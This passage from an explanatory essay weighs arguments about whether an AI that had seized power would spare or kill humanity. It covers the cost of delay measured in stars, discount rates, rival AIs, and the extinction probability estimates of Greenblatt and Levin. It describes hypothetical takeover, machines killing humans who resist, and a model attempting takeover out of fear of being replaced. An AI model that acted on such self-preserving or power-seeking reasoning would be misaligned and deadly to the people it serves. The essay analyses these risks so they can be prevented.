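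His evidence comes mostly from humans, whose record is mixed. Governments and charities spend more than $100 billion a year on protecting nature, which is over a thousandth of world output, yet people still drive species to extinction because they want the land. So a willingness to spend a thousandth on nature in general doesn't guarantee that any particular species will survive. Humanity's chances would be better if keeping it alive really did take only a billionth of an agent's resources.

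The AI might also spare people in return for something from others. Greenblatt thinks it could meet aliens who would offer such a deal because they wanted humans alive. He also takes seriously acausal trade, in which two parties that can't communicate make a deal by each predicting what the other would do.

In an example from Christiano, humans in some other world keep control of their AI. They could create simulated AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that really had defeated humanity couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation, so it might spare people for the reward. A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, holds that an agent should help distant strangers because its own choice is evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Soares says this idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked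 at it closely. But he finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

These arguments assume very little about the AI, but they depend on a demanding assumption about others. Someone must exist who cares about humans in particular, has enough resources to trade for their survival, and wouldn't accept a different species or a stored copy instead.

### Slight care and a slight share

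A critic of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that an AI that cares slightly about people might not spend even a small share of its resources on them. Someone who likes peaches a hundred times as much as apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

Suppose the AI's score is simply the number of stars it eventually gets, plus a bonus *v*, measured in stars, if humanity survives. A month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars if each galaxy has 100 billion. The AI waits only if

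v > 25 billion stars

These stars are one part in 60 billion of the total, but their small share would make a difference only if the AI valued extra stars less as it got more of them, or had a separate rule against killing for a small gain.

A reader of Redwood Research's post imagines an AI that loses one point for every human killed and gains 1,000 points for every star, and supposes that it would slow its industry to save people. Killing eight billion people would lose the AI eight billion points, as many as it gains from eight million stars. But delay loses it nearly 10,000 stars every second, so it would wait only about 14 minutes to save them.

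Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring from the critic's, in which an agent would give up a billionth of what it owns to keep people alive even after learning how enormously rich it is. He considers this fairly natural, since even people who judge everything by its consequences probably wouldn't wipe out an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. The critic thought this describes humans and parliaments better than an AI trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system to earn the highest score it can.

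Nobody knows which description would fit a superintelligence. There is some evidence for each, because current AI systems are trained both to imitate people, who have such scruples, and to score well on tasks.

An AI with a faint preference about Earth might also prefer to change it rather than preserve it. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn this planet in particular into a giant data centre. Because so few resources are at stake, a slight wish to do something else with Earth could outweigh their value just as easily as a slight wish to preserve it.

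### When an AI is in a hurry

The price in galaxies is low only for an agent that doesn't mind waiting. Economists describe impatience with a discount rate, the percentage by which a reward loses value for each year it is postponed. At a rate *r*, a short delay of *t* years costs a share of about

r × t

If an agent discounts the future at 1% a year, a month's delay loses it 0.08% of everything it hopes to gain. That is 50 million times the loss to an agent that lost only the galaxies that moved out of reach in that month. Greenblatt thinks a very small motive to spare people would no longer be enough if a month's delay lost the agent much more than one part in a million. The loss reaches one part in a million at a discount rate of about 0.001% a year.

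An AI that discounted the future at 1% a year would place almost no value on other galaxies, since the nearest large one is 2.5 million light years away. It would care about what it could build near the Sun in the next few centuries. Earth's factories would matter much more to it, because they would be most of what it had in the early years.

Greenblatt observes that impatience also makes takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from power that arrives late and would be more willing to accept a deal with people. *Quick polls on AGI doom* points out that an AI might also be in a hurry because companies usually replace a model after a year or so. A model that expected to be shut down might attempt a takeover even with poor odds, and such an attempt would be more likely to involve violence.

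An AI might also intend to spare people but neglect to do it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at acting on very minor priorities that take very few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial project might do better, and he calls this kind of failure plausible but unlikely.

### Rivals and owners

Even a patient AI loses ground to a competitor if it delays briefly. Suppose two AIs of equal size share the world's industry, and one stops growing for a month to protect people. The paused AI's share falls from 50% to just under 48% if industry doubles every seven months, and to 21% if it doubles every 16 days. In a war, the smaller side might then lose everything. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

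If both AIs waited, neither would fall behind, and each would lose only one part in 60 billion, so they have good reason to agree on a pause if each can check on the other. But they would have the same incentive to agree to divide up Earth, and one commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that they might overlook humanity in the negotiations. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the winner would have no competitive reason to hurry once it had won.

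People could also lose Earth to industry without any AI seizing power. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to nearly everyone being killed according to who intends the killing: a state, an institution such as a company, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody.

Their story for that category begins with AI systems that handle business correspondence. Robots become common, gain legal rights, take over most jobs and soon buy and sell most of the world's goods. The only humans who still matter economically are the few who own robots. In one region after another, farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops. Food runs short, and pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up. People protest, but they are a minority of voters by then, and the machines kill those who turn violent. Most of the others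 starve within a few years of the end of farming.

A hectare covered with Binder's film would produce about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth $35,000 at one US cent each, whereas a good hectare of maize brings in roughly $2,000. As farms closed to make room for the film, food would become more expensive until some land went back to crops, but only people with money could buy what it grew. Landowners could save farming at small cost if they all refused to sell, since the panels could go in the deserts instead, but one landowner's refusal would make little difference.

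The politics is the weaker part of the story. Governments already restrict what owners may build on farmland, and hungry voters would demand more restrictions. The story avoids this problem by giving robots the vote. It moves from chatbots that answer business letters to robots that outnumber human voters in less than a decade. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to prevent. A slower version, in which human owners of automated companies lobby against limits on land use, would require fewer strange events.

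### Putting odds on it

Greenblatt assigns probabilities to his reasons, assuming a takeover has happened. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from its own preferences or from trade. He puts the chance that impatience, rivalry or irrationality would make a small motive insufficient at about 20%. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that people are safe from industrial expansion. He then adjusts this upward because the AI might care a lot about people or might not want to expand quickly.

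That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AI actively wants people dead or drastically altered, and about 5% for killing during the takeover. In total, he estimates about a 25% chance of extinction, with half of all people dying on average.

These numbers are judgements, and nobody has measured anything that could confirm them. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The result depends most on the 85%. One reader of the notes would go no higher than 10 to 15% for the same quantity, and allowed only about 1% for care that comes from training. Replacing the 85% with 12.5%, the midpoint of that reader's range, lowers the chance that people are safe from about 70% to 10%. *Quick polls on AGI doom* reports a median estimate of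 15% for the chance that advanced AI causes a mass loss of life. That question did not assume a takeover, and only 12 people answered.

In a reply to Greenblatt's notes, John Clark Levin doubts that industry would kill people gradually. He argues that people would fight if they saw that the oceans were going to boil. Either they would win while the AI was still weak enough to beat, or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Billions could die as a side effect while others lived on only if the AI cared enough about people to disarm them without killing them, but not enough to stop its factories from killing them.

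Levin also expects human defences to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and armies protect civilians until they are defeated. He notes that about half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board. He therefore puts most of the probability at the two extremes, with 63% on a superintelligence killing less than 1% of people, 29% on it killing everyone or leaving only a tiny remnant, and 8% on anything in between. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

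People might well resist while they still hold some power. They could see solar film spreading across farmland in satellite images, and they would go hungry well before the sea was warm. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people do resist and the machines kill them for it, so some of the killing is deliberate even though nobody set out to kill people.

The objection is weaker after a takeover as Greenblatt defines it, because the AI already has effectively all power. If guarding people takes less than a trillionth of its resources, as Christiano thinks, the AI doesn't have to exterminate them to be safe. It could disarm them at the start and decide later how much of Earth to leave them.
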